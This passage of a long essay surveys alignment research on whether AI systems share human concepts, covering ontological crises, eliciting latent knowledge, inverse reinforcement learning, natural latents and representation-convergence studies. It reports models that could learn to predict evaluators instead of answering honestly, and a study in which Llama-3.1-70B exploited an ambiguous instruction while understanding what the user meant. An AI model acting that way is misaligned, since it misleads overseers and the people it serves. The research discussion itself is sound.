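The lack of a one-word translation for *safuu* is weak evidence for this. Hindi *māmā* has no one-word translation either, but "mother's brother" explains it completely. An explanation of *safuu* is less complete because it relies on words like "respect" and "order", and an outsider still has to learn which acts show respect and which disturb the order. Yardımcı reviews 57 qualitative and theoretical studies, but reviewing descriptions does not test whether outsiders can learn to apply a concept.

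A researcher could test whether outsiders share the concept of *safuu* by describing a few hundred acts to Borana speakers and asking which ones violate it. Outsiders would read the best available explanation of *safuu*, study the verdicts on half of the acts, and predict the rest. If they soon predicted about as well as one Borana speaker predicts another, *safuu* would seem to combine familiar considerations in an unfamiliar proportion. If they kept making mistakes that no Borana speaker would make, that would be much better evidence that the outsiders did not share the concept.

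## Why does giving an AI a goal depend on matching its concepts to ours?

An AI system is an outsider to human concepts, much as an English speaker is to *safuu*. If its developers want it to avoid harm, some part of its ontology has to correspond to harm, and they have to tie the goal to that part. Alignment researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2011, mostly assuming for simplicity that people have a single concept to match. The problem is hard even with that assumption, and harder if people have several different concepts.

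### When a goal outlives its ontology

The earliest version of this problem concerns an agent that revises its model of what the world is made of. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows only classical physics and has the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly defined objects, its goal may no longer refer to anything in its ontology. In that case, it cannot tell good outcomes from bad ones until something translates the goal into the new ontology.

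One way to avoid this is to define the goal by what the agent senses, such as the reading on a thermometer, which stays defined even if the agent's theory of physics changes. But people want the room to be warm, and an agent with that goal could warm only the thermometer.

The alternative is to map the new ontology onto the old one. If *U* gives the value of each state in the old ontology, and φ(*o* | *s*) is the probability that a new state *s* corresponds to an old state *o*, then the value of the new state is

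$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(o)$$

De Blanc's program searched for the mapping between two ontologies that let each predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. He tried it on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then discovers that there are five places. The program mapped the ends to the ends and split the new middle place about equally between the two old inner ones. The agent's goal therefore carried over, with a value of 1 for the right-hand end and 0 for everywhere else.

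That goal was easy to translate because the agent could see when it was at the end. If its goal had been to stand in the left half of the corridor, the same mapping would have given the middle place a value of about 0.5. The old corridor had four places and no middle one, so the old concept of "left half" did not settle whether a middle place counted. Two programmers who had always agreed about the old corridor might now disagree, and comparing the structure of the two ontologies could not show which programmer was right.

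### Caring about things nobody can see

The alignment researcher John Wentworth described a more general difficulty he called the pointers problem. Much of what people value is latent, meaning they infer it and never observe it directly. For example, they care whether a friend is happy but see only the friend's behaviour. To give an AI the goal of making the friend happy, someone has to find what, if anything, in the AI's ontology corresponds to the friend's happiness.

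*The pointers problem distilled* uses depression as an example. People use the concept to explain a cluster of symptoms and to predict what might help. An AI might represent how a patient's sleep, appetite and mood affect one another in more detail than any doctor could, yet have no single variable that corresponds to depression. It would then be unclear what "cure her depression" refers to in the AI's ontology. Training the AI to produce outcomes that people approve of does not solve this, because people can only judge what they can see, so the AI might learn to make patients seem well without curing them.

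### Is the diamond still in the vault?

Perhaps the AI could tell people about the things they cannot see. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this idea with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose predicted video looks best. A video that appears to show the diamond on its pedestal will look good even if a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake. But the AI must represent the theft somehow, or it could not have predicted what the camera would show afterwards.

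The developers therefore train an extra component, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" from the AI's internal representations. They can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases:

- A direct translator finds what in the AI's ontology corresponds to the diamond's location. If the AI represents what is at every point in space, the translator checks which points contain the diamond and reports whether they are inside the vault.
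- A human simulator predicts what a person who watched the video would say.

If a theft is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator will report that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator will report that it is still there.

Christiano and colleagues considered many ways to favour the translator and found a counterexample to each. One was to penalise complicated reporters, since a simulator needs a whole model of how people think. But the more the AI's ontology differs from a person's, the more complicated translation becomes, until simulating the person is simpler. They worried less about a neat difference, such as an AI that represents the world as atoms instead of objects, than about a messy one that nobody could describe as higher-level or lower-level. They did not know how much of the remaining difficulty came from mismatched ontologies, and said it could be 50% or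 5%.

Even with matching ontologies, feedback on an AI's answers cannot guarantee honesty. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves this for any training method that has no preference between equally capable systems, if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside the training data. Perfect feedback during training does not help, because an honest system and one that predicts the evaluator give the same answers on the training data. The proof shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely, and it does not rule out methods that inspect a system's internals. It also assumes that the AI and its developers share all their variables and that every question refers unambiguously to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption it may be hard even to define an honest answer.

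### Does Alice prefer fast food?

An AI could also learn what people value by watching them. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's actions and works out which goals would explain them. The program usually assumes that the person represents the situation the same way it does. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of someone who stands in a bike lane because they have no concept of one. An observer who assumes that this person understands bike lanes could conclude that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

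The remedy is to infer the person's representation and values together:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})\, P(R, \tilde{T})$$

Here ζ is what the person did, *R* is what they value, and *T̃* is their simplified picture of what each action would lead to.

In one of their examples, Alice wants coffee and likes a bakery better than a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach only by cutting through an unlocked building, but she thinks all the buildings are locked, so she goes to the restaurant. Suppose this happens twice, and on a third trip, to a part of town where the bakery is on the street, she goes to the bakery. Suppose also that she chooses her favourite 95% of the time when she thinks she can reach both places. An observer can then calculate how likely the three trips would be under each explanation:

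| Alice prefers | Knows about unlocked buildings? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 1 × 1 × 0.05 = 0.050 |
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 1 × 1 × 0.95 = 0.950 |

An observer who assumes Alice knows about the unlocked buildings will compare only the two "yes" rows and be 95% sure that she prefers fast food. An observer who starts with all four explanations equally likely will be 91% sure that she prefers the bakery.

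Rane and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with small mazes, where some travellers did not notice the shortcuts. A program that assumed every traveller noticed them inferred, with high confidence, the wrong preference for one who had not. A program that allowed for the possibility that the traveller had missed the shortcuts inferred the correct preference.

They also cite a limit, from a 2021 paper by Luca Viano and colleagues, on how much reward a learner could lose by misjudging someone's picture of the world:

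$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\, \max_{s,a} \lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a) \rVert_1$$

*R*<sub>max</sub> is the largest reward for one step, γ is how much each step counts relative to the one before, and the last term is the largest difference between the real effects of an action and the effects the person expects. Mistaking an open door for a locked one makes that term 2. With γ = 0.9 and a largest reward of 1, the limit is 180, but the total rewards from any two ways of acting can differ by at most 20. The limit is therefore too high to be useful for mistakes like Alice's, and the simulation is better evidence that they matter.

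To see whether people make such inferences, Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants the travellers' routes and asked which goal each traveller preferred. In three of the four scenarios, 98 or 99% answered correctly. In the hard one, where the traveller had missed the shortcuts and usually ended up at the less preferred goal, 70% did. Participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with the program that considered both possibilities and at 0.76 with the other program, but each correlation rests on only four scenarios. The instructions had warned participants that travellers might not notice the shortcuts, so the experiment shows that most people can take another person's picture of the world into account when someone reminds them to.

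Alice and the observer share the concept of a building but have different beliefs about some buildings, so the bike lane is a better example of a missing concept. The same calculation applies to both, as long as the observer's list of possible explanations includes the right one. Including it was easy in a maze with one kind of shortcut, but it would be much harder for an AI that had to list every concept of fairness a person might have.

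### Several correct translations

All these proposals involve finding the human concept that a goal refers to. If a word has several variants, there are several concepts to find. Suppose that 50% of people have one variant of "harm", 30% have another and 20% have a third. The probability that two random people share a variant is

$$0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.38$$

This is within the range that Marti and colleagues estimated for animal names. A direct translator could connect the word to the AI's ontology in three ways. Each would be correct for some people, but even the most popular would be wrong for half the people.

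Disagreement also makes it harder to train a direct translator. If people with different variants label the training examples, a translator that sticks to one variant will seem to make mistakes whenever the labeller has another, while a human simulator that predicts each labeller's answers will not. Christiano and colleagues recognise that any arbitrariness in people's answers favours the simulator, and suggest penalising an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than an alternative. This depends on people knowing which cases are contested, but they have only a rough idea of which of their own answers are unusual, so many would confidently penalise an answer that is correct on someone else's variant. Even if they did recognise the contested cases, the training would no longer determine how the reporter answers them.

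Better-informed evaluators would not remove the problem. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, so that it can apply an ideal evaluator's standard when it is used. An ideal evaluator would know whether the diamond was in the vault, but could know every fact about a price war and still have to decide whether a shopkeeper's losses counted as harm.

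### The 40 plans that matter

Suppose an AI runs a chain of shops, and its goal is to make as much profit as possible without harming anyone. It considers 1,000 plans. For 960 of them, the classification is the same under all three variants of "harm", with 700 harmless and 260 harmful. The other 40, such as driving small rivals out of business, are harmless under the AI's variant but harmful under at least one of the others.

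Even with agreement on 96% of plans, the AI can be likely to choose a contested one, because it picks the most profitable of the 740 plans it counts as harmless. If the 40 contested plans among them are no more profitable than the rest, the chance that it picks one is 40/740, or about 5%. If profits follow bell curves with the same spread, the chance rises to 51% when contested plans are on average one standard deviation more profitable, and to 96% when they are two standard deviations more profitable. A test on 50 random plans could miss the problem, since it would have about a one in eight chance of including no contested plans.

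This argument assumes that the AI compares many plans and chooses the best, rather than accepting the first that seems good enough. It also assumes that the AI treats its own variant of the concept as settled, that nobody with a different variant can veto its choice, and that the contested plans are better in other respects. The last assumption seems likely to hold for a rule that limits what a business may do, because a plan can be profitable for the same reason that some people consider it harmful. It is less likely to hold where the disputed feature has nothing to do with profit.

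There is some evidence that language models will choose a convenient interpretation. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) told models to keep as many objects, such as gold rings, as possible, but to comply with a user who asked for "some". Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, gave away exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials, including some in which it had 10,000. When the researchers asked what the user wanted, it correctly answered more than one. Several other models gave away more, though some of those exploited ambiguous tax laws or game rules instead. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers deliberately gave them conflicting instructions. The experiment still shows that a model can understand what someone means and act on another interpretation. If people have different variants of a concept,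 a model could choose a convenient one without ignoring what its user meant, because the user might share that variant while the people affected did not.

Finally, the disagreement has to be about something important. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the result of optimising a measure that differs from the true goal depends on how common very large discrepancies between the two are. If these are common enough, pushing the measure higher eventually becomes useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a milder possibility, in which the measure stops tracking the goal but the goal keeps improving. If the worst of the 40 plans only annoys a few customers, even people who call it harmful may think the extra profit justifies it, but they will not if it ruins a town.

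An AI with the broadest variant of "harm" would avoid all 40 plans. But a broad concept is not the cautious choice for every goal. An AI told to help people, with a broad variant of "help", might spend its effort on things that many people would not consider help.

### Nobody disputes where the diamond is

One reply is that the most important questions are about plain facts. People with different concepts of harm can agree that a diamond has left a vault or that a person has died. Christiano and colleagues restrict their problem to questions like these, which have an unambiguous answer for anyone who understands what happened. A participant in the discussion of *ARC's first technical report*, which announced their work, defines the right answer as what people would say if the sensors were working as intended.

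Their method can also avoid some borderline cases. If someone replaces a chair piece by piece overnight, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it is plainly false that it looks the same because nothing happened to it. By asking why things look as they do, people can often learn what they need to know without settling what the word covers.

This is a strong reply for vaults, cameras and deaths. Christiano and colleagues go further and suggest that an AI could keep people safe without handling ambiguous cases, because if it is unclear whether people are "alive, healthy, happy", something has already gone wrong. That is convincing for "alive", but it is often unclear whether someone who is grieving is healthy, or whether someone exhausted by a new baby is happy, and this doesn't necessarily mean that something has gone wrong. An AI that avoided every unclear case of health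 would be of little use to a doctor.

### Elms and beeches

Another reply is that individual variation does not matter because the meaning of a word is public. The philosopher Hilary Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but he argued that his word "elm" still referred to elms because the trees themselves and the experts who can identify them fix its meaning. Tyler Burge made a similar argument about the patient who thinks that arthritis can occur in muscles. If this holds generally, an AI should match the public concept and treat people's variations on it as mistakes.

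This is reasonable for trees and diseases, but no one has final authority over what counts as harm, fairness or a vegetable. A court can define such a word for its own purposes, but not for everyone who uses it. Public usage may not determine a single meaning either. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024) recall W. V. O. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean a rabbit or an undetached part of a rabbit, and nothing the linguist observes will rule out either meaning. They add that people with much the same experience of the world often have different notions of love or democracy.

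Even when a word's public meaning is clear, an AI may be wrong to match it. Suppose a man who cannot tell elms from beeches asks a gardening robot to cut down the elm, meaning the beech that shades his kitchen. A robot that goes by the public meaning will cut down the wrong tree. To do what he wants, it needs to know what he thinks "elm" means as well as the word's public meaning.

### Could the AI just ask?

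The robot could avoid this mistake by pointing at the tree and asking. More generally, an AI might not need its own concept of harm if it deferred to people. Christiano and colleagues sketch an ambitious version of this, in which a person uses the AI's honest answers about plain facts to choose whom to trust with later decisions, usually a version of themselves from the next day. That person chooses the next, and so on. Meanwhile, the AI keeps everyone safe and leaves the hard questions to people who have had longer to think about them.

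This greatly reduces the number of concepts the AI has to match, but someone has to decide whose answers count. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, compares an AI and its user to an agent and a principal in economics, such as a lawyer and a client. Problems arise when the principal specifies the wrong objective, or when one side knows things the other does not. Deference helps when the objective is wrong. But an AI that knows more than the person it asks can still influence the answer by choosing what to tell them, and that person's approval does not show that everyone else affected would approve.

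An AI that defers also needs a concept of manipulation, so that it does not get people's agreement in the wrong way. Christiano and colleagues imagine a ten-second advertisement so well designed that five years later the viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. They admit that an AI limited to plain facts would not recognise this as manipulation. They tentatively suggest comparing the viewer with the people the viewer would have become after watching other advertisements, almost none of whom would care about paperclips. This might catch extreme cases, but it would not settle whether mentioning a plan's advantages first, or asking for permission when someone is tired, counts as manipulation. People probably disagree about both.

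Asking works best when both sides know there is something to ask about. Shared language can hide conceptual differences, so *Alignment Games* (2026) proposes ways for a person and an AI to uncover and repair them as they work together. The AI that runs the shops could ask its owners about all 1,000 plans, but that would save them little work. If it asks only about the plans it finds doubtful, it may carry out one of the 40 contested plans without asking, because they are plainly harmless under its own variant of the concept.

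## Would an AI arrive at human concepts by itself?

The AI that runs the shops would be easier to steer if it had already picked up people's concept of harm while learning to predict the world, because its developers would then have to find the concept in the AI but not teach it. John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives some reason to hope this will happen. According to the hypothesis, the world has summaries so useful for prediction that many kinds of learner will find them.

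Temperature is a good example. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, and their collisions quickly make the details of their motion in one corner of a container useless for predicting another. But someone who measures the average energy in one corner can predict what a thermometer will show in the rest of the container. A physicist on another planet would probably have the concept of temperature too.

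The way children learn words also suggests that some groupings stand out. A new word could apply to any subset of twenty toys, which gives it 2²⁰, or about a million, possible meanings. A child with no preference among these would have to ask about every toy, but real children need only a handful of examples. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) infer in *Natural Latents* that children rule out nearly all possible meanings before they hear the word. That seems right, but children all have human brains, so it doesn't show whether the groupings come from the toys or from the children.

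### Two batches of coin flips

Wentworth and Lorell ask when one agent can be sure that its concept can be translated into another agent's ontology. They treat concepts as latent variables. A latent Λ is natural over two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, if it meets two conditions. The first is mediation, which means that once you know the latent, neither part gives any further information about the other.

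$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The second is redundancy: either part alone is enough to work out the latent.

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

Suppose a bag holds equal numbers of two kinds of coin, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin and flips it nine times in the morning and nine times in the afternoon. If most of the morning's flips are heads, most of the afternoon's almost certainly will be too. But someone who knows which kind of coin it is learns nothing more about the afternoon's flips from the morning's, so the coin's kind satisfies mediation exactly. It also nearly satisfies redundancy, because guessing the kind from the majority in either batch is wrong only about once in 1,100 times.

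Alice classifies the coin as a heads coin or a tails coin, while Bob describes how its weight is distributed. If Bob's description fully explains why the two batches resemble each other, it must include enough information to work out the coin's kind. Alice's concept is then a function of Bob's, even if he has never thought of coins as coming in two kinds.

The theorem generalises this. Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about *X*₁ and *X*₂, and each has a latent that satisfies mediation. Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if hers is natural. The "only if" part holds because Bob's latent could be a complete record of the morning's flips, or of the afternoon's. Alice's latent must therefore be recoverable from either record alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, each can work out the other's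 latent from their own.

When the conditions hold only approximately, the conclusion also holds only approximately. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, the coin's probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1, and each batch has 1,000 flips. After seeing one batch, a person has an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other has more heads or tails, compared with 1 bit before seeing either. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines a batch's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

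Most of this uncertainty comes from coins within about three percentage points of fair, which make up about 6% of all coins. For a perfectly fair coin, the uncertainty is a full bit. Two people judging from different batches would agree on whether nearly any coin favours heads, but they would agree only half the time about the fairest coins. The average error can therefore be small even when agreement on borderline cases is no better than chance.

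### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions about the parts in question and divide the world into those parts in the same way. An AI that can foresee a theft that people cannot will not share their predictions about the vault. It might still share their predictions about how a diamond looks from the left and from the right, which could be enough for it to share their concept of a diamond.

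Natural latents also don't always exist. Two parts of a system have an exact one only if something that each part reveals on its own accounts for everything they have in common. Boster observed that birds' features come in bundles, which suggests that a species comes close to being an exact natural latent. A robin's beak and its eggs each identify it as a robin, and once someone knows it is a robin, the beak reveals little more about the eggs. A companion post, also called *Natural Latents*, suggests that the general properties of dogs are a natural latent between individual dogs.

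Even when a natural latent exists, the theorem guarantees only that the other agent has the information. Bob's complete record of the morning's flips contains the coin's kind, but no single item in the record corresponds to it. Wentworth and Lorell argue that real systems will tend to represent natural latents explicitly. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains what the parts have in common, which suits a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that every part reveals, which suits a system that cannot rely on any one input. The natural abstraction hypothesis therefore depends on this plausible but informal argument and on evidence about real learners, as well as on the theorem.

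### Good earth and bad earth

The K'ekchi' farmers who divided soils into "good earth" and "bad earth" were thinking about maize. An AI with no use for maize could describe every soil perfectly without making that distinction.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks many of the concepts people care about most are like this. He expects an AI's ontology to overlap with a human one on purely predictive concepts, such as "electron". He expects less overlap on concepts about what one can do with things, and least on concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, such as "easy to understand". Whether a proof is easy depends on the reader as well as the proof, and an AI that never experiences effort might instead sort proofs by which of its own methods work on them. He thinks the boundaries of human values also depend on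 the mind, and that most people fail to notice because they mistake those boundaries for features of the world.

Human minds are part of the world, so an AI that predicts people well needs to represent what they find easy, painful or unfair. It can do this without sharing their reactions, just as a cook can learn which foods a guest finds disgusting without sharing the disgust. This is a good reason to expect a capable AI to have such concepts, but not to expect it to use them when it evaluates its own plans.

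Predicting people doesn't single out one concept either. If a couple have both a Catholic annulment and a civil divorce, a priest may say they were never married, while a lawyer may say they were. An AI that predicts what both will say will represent two concepts of marriage, and its developers will still have to choose one.

Christiano and colleagues hoped to teach an AI human concepts through factual questions and leave questions of value to people. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, argues that this cannot work for situations very unlike the training examples. When people meet something their concepts don't cover, they revise those concepts in ways that depend on their values, which purely factual questions leave out.

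The concept of death may be an example. Ventilators allowed a patient's heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, and earlier usage didn't settle whether such a patient was dead. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed a new definition that counted these patients as dead. The committee cited the burden on families and hospitals, as well as disputes over obtaining organs for transplants. An AI that had learned the concept of death perfectly from earlier cases could not have predicted the change without knowing what people cared about.

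Miles offers an argument, not a proof, and not every revision depends on values. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) proposes a purely mathematical account in which a new case goes to whichever concept gives the shorter description of it. In one of Hu's examples, which fits the account well, Greek astronomers had separate names for the morning star and the evening star. Merging them into one planet makes the sky simpler to describe, whatever one's values. The account works less well for Pluto, another of Hu's examples, because astronomers can agree on every measurement of Pluto and still disagree about whether a planet must have cleared its orbit of other bodies. Their answers depend partly on what they want to use the word "planet" for, and disputes about harm look more like this case than the first.

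### Do different models converge?

If the world has summaries that any good learner will find, separately trained models should come to represent things alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that they do. They compared 78 vision models and found that the more tasks the models could solve, the more similar their representations were. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. For each of *n* image–caption pairs, they found the *k* images that a vision model placed nearest to the image, and the *k* captions that a language model placed nearest to the caption. They then measured how far the two sets of neighbours overlapped:

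$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_{\text{image}}(i) \cap N_{\text{text}}(i)|}{k}$$

Better language models overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only 0.16 out of 1, meaning the two models shared an average of 1.6 out of ten neighbours. That is far more than the 0.1 or so neighbours they would share by chance among 1,024 pairs, but still far from complete agreement. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a substantial difference.

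*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* suggests three reasons why models might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to find the best of them, and neural networks favour simple solutions. The paper also acknowledges that models can converge only on information they all receive. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", so comparing images with captions can hardly test abstract concepts like fairness.

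Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can score higher on similarity by chance. Wider representations raise some similarity scores even for unrelated data, and deeper models give researchers more layers from which to pick the best match. To correct for this, the team shuffled the captions many times and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between a language model's capability and its overall similarity to vision models from 0.86 to 0.45 on a standard measure. The correlation stayed near 0.85 when similarity was measured by how many nearest neighbours the models shared. They conclude that models are converging on which things are close together, but not on how far apart things are.

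*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million, and the overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, an image of a car has few other cars nearby, so both models pick the same ones. In a large one, the vision model may pick a car photographed from the same angle, while the language model picks a caption about the same make, and both choices are reasonable. The overlap fell much less for pairs of models trained on the same kind of data. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language models share broad categories but arrange items differently within them.

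*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the items in each model into the shortest possible network and found that the networks of more capable models shared more links. Agreement weakened when they also required the links to have similar lengths.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that these conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used tests of different strictness. An item's ten nearest neighbours make up about 1% of a collection of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of a collection of 15 million, so matching them in the larger collection requires much finer agreement. If the neighbourhood is a fixed share of the collection, the overlap between models stays fairly stable as the collection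 grows, as Koepke and colleagues also found. Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links that two models' networks share join an item to its nearest neighbour, so You and colleagues' global test mostly measures local agreement. They also show that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend, so it remains unclear whether models are converging in their overall arrangement.

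Even with these caveats, models roughly match in which things they treat as alike. That is one part of sharing a concept, but none of these tests measures where a model draws a concept's boundary. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) goes further and argues that similar representations don't establish that two models represent the same thing. It calls for studying how models use their representations in tasks, which would also help show what role a concept plays in a model's evaluations.

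### Models and the average person

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, gave two models the triad test that anthropologists use for kin terms, but with 1,854 everyday objects. These objects make 1.06 billion possible triads, and people had already judged 4.7 million of them online. GPT-3.5 judged the same triads from written descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision judged them from pictures. For the people and for each model, the researchers found 66 dimensions that predicted the choices, such as how closely an object is related to food or animals.

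Of each model's 66 dimensions, 31 for GPT-3.5 and 42 for Gemini correlated above 0.4 with a human dimension. This is well above chance, but two dimensions correlated at 0.4 share only 16% of their variance. Among the mismatches, people had dimensions for red, white and black, and for tubular and rounded shapes, while the models had separate ones for vegetables, livestock and headwear. People sometimes picked the odd one out by colour where GPT-3.5 used what the objects were for.

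Both models are now old, and current ones may do better, especially with images. But other work suggests that learning from text alone leaves a similar gap. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,400 words. Text-only models matched people on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but not on sensory and motor features. Huh and colleagues, however, found that language models arrange colours much as people see them. A model could learn from text that red is closer to orange than to blue, and still not use colour when it compares a fire engine with a strawberry.

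*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) gives more reason for optimism, reporting that models that had to infer concepts from context formed representations that predicted human judgments and resembled patterns of brain activity. However, Chen Shani and colleagues found in 2025 that language models form broad categories much like people's but poorly capture which members are typical. Such a model might class both robins and penguins as birds without treating penguins as less typical.

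In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) found that vision models do not capture all the levels at which people organise objects, from fine distinctions to broad ones. Training the models on human judgments brought them closer to doing so, which suggests they had not learned that structure from images on their own.

All these comparisons use pooled human answers, which in Du and colleagues' study came from 12,340 people. A model could match the average closely and still differ from most people about a contested case.

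### Learning from people is not discovery

These experiments are also poor tests of whether an AI would arrive at human concepts by itself, because the models could have picked up those concepts from material people made. Language models learn from human writing, whose words already divide the world as people do. Du and colleagues even gave GPT-3.5 definitions from sources such as Wikipedia. Vision models learn mostly from photographs, which people take of things that interest them, at a human scale and in visible light. Huh and colleagues add that developers often try to make AI resemble people, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

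A better test would use a learner that had never seen anything people had written, drawn or photographed. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) comes closer to this by comparing models that learn to predict how actions will change an environment. Researchers still choose the environment, though, and a model could not learn about fairness from an environment with no people in it.

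This question matters more for systems that learn mainly from their own experience than for today's chatbots, which get human concepts from human text whether or not the concepts are natural. Concepts that help a system predict will probably survive training on its own experience, while those it got only from text might drift.

Human cultures provide a second test, because many developed their vocabularies with little contact. The results fit Yudkowsky's ordering fairly well, since cultures agree more about birds and colours than about emotions or how much intentions matter. But cultures are not independent learners either, because they have borrowed from one another for thousands of years, and their members all have the same kind of eyes, need food and raise children.

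Disagreement between cultures is therefore better evidence than agreement is about whether an AI would arrive at human concepts by itself. If people with the same senses and needs divide a domain in several ways, a machine without those senses and needs is unlikely to settle on any one of those ways unaided. Agreement may come from something the machine lacks. People everywhere count a broken leg as a harm, for example, but that may be because nearly all of them know what pain feels like.

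## Whose concepts do language models reproduce?

Comparing models with the average person hides how much people vary. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale gets one answer, although some of the people who wrote its training text would have said chicken and others whale. That answer may reflect the most common concept of a penguin, an unusual one, or a blend that nobody holds. It may also depend on the language of the question. To find out, researchers have prompted models to imitate groups of people and compared models' answers with survey responses.

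### Eighteen hundred simulated Americans

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, gave ten open models two tasks that psychologists had already given to people. To simulate many respondents with one model, they either began each prompt with a short description of a person's race, gender, home town, age and job, or raised the temperature setting, which makes the model's choice of words more random. As controls, they put unrelated or scrambled text before the question.

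The first task was to name the colour most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk" and "obligation". Everyone did this twice. If people have different associations, one person's two choices should be closer together than two people's choices are. Murthy and colleagues measured diversity for each word as

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{|w_i - b|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

where *w<sub>i</sub>* is the distance between person *i*'s two choices and *b* is the average distance between different people's choices. Black and white are 100 units apart. People scored 15.82 on average, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 units, and no model reached that score.

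As printed, the formula can count randomness as diversity. Suppose everyone associates "obligation" equally with two colours 45 units apart, and picks one at random each time. Half of them will pick the same colour twice, so their *w* will be 0, and the other half will have a *w* of 45. Since *b* is 22.5, everybody's gap is 22.5 and the score is 15.9, although they all have the same associations. One person's two choices were generally closer together than different people's choices, so the human diversity is not just noise. But a higher score doesn't show that a simulated population contains distinct individuals, since unrelated and scrambled text raised the models' diversity more than descriptions of people did.

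The second task used Marti and colleagues' questions about animals and politicians, with up to 1,800 simulated respondents. Murthy and colleagues estimated the probability that a word has more than one variant. For people, it averaged 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. These averages seem low, given that Marti and colleagues counted at least five variants for every animal, but Murthy and colleagues chose a version of the clustering model that favours fewer clusters. The probability was even lower for most of the language models. Unlike people, the models also didn't vary more about politicians than about animals.

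The ten models formed five pairs, and one model in each pair had preference training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people or another AI prefer. On average, these models scored about 0.5 lower on colours, and their probability of having more than one variant was about 8 percentage points lower. Both effects are statistically reliable, but the first is tiny compared with the human score of 15.82, so preference training explains little of the gap between models and people. Four of the five preference-trained models had learned from an AI's preferences. The fifth, Llama-Chat, had learned from people's, but its partner gave too many invalid answers to use, so the study is poor evidence about human feedback.

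An individual usually gives the same answer about penguins when asked again, so a chatbot that always does so is not defective. Its lack of variety matters if someone uses it in place of a sample of people or assumes that its variant of the concept is the only one. Murthy and colleagues did not measure how many people hold each model's variant.

### Sixty answers about hunger and corruption

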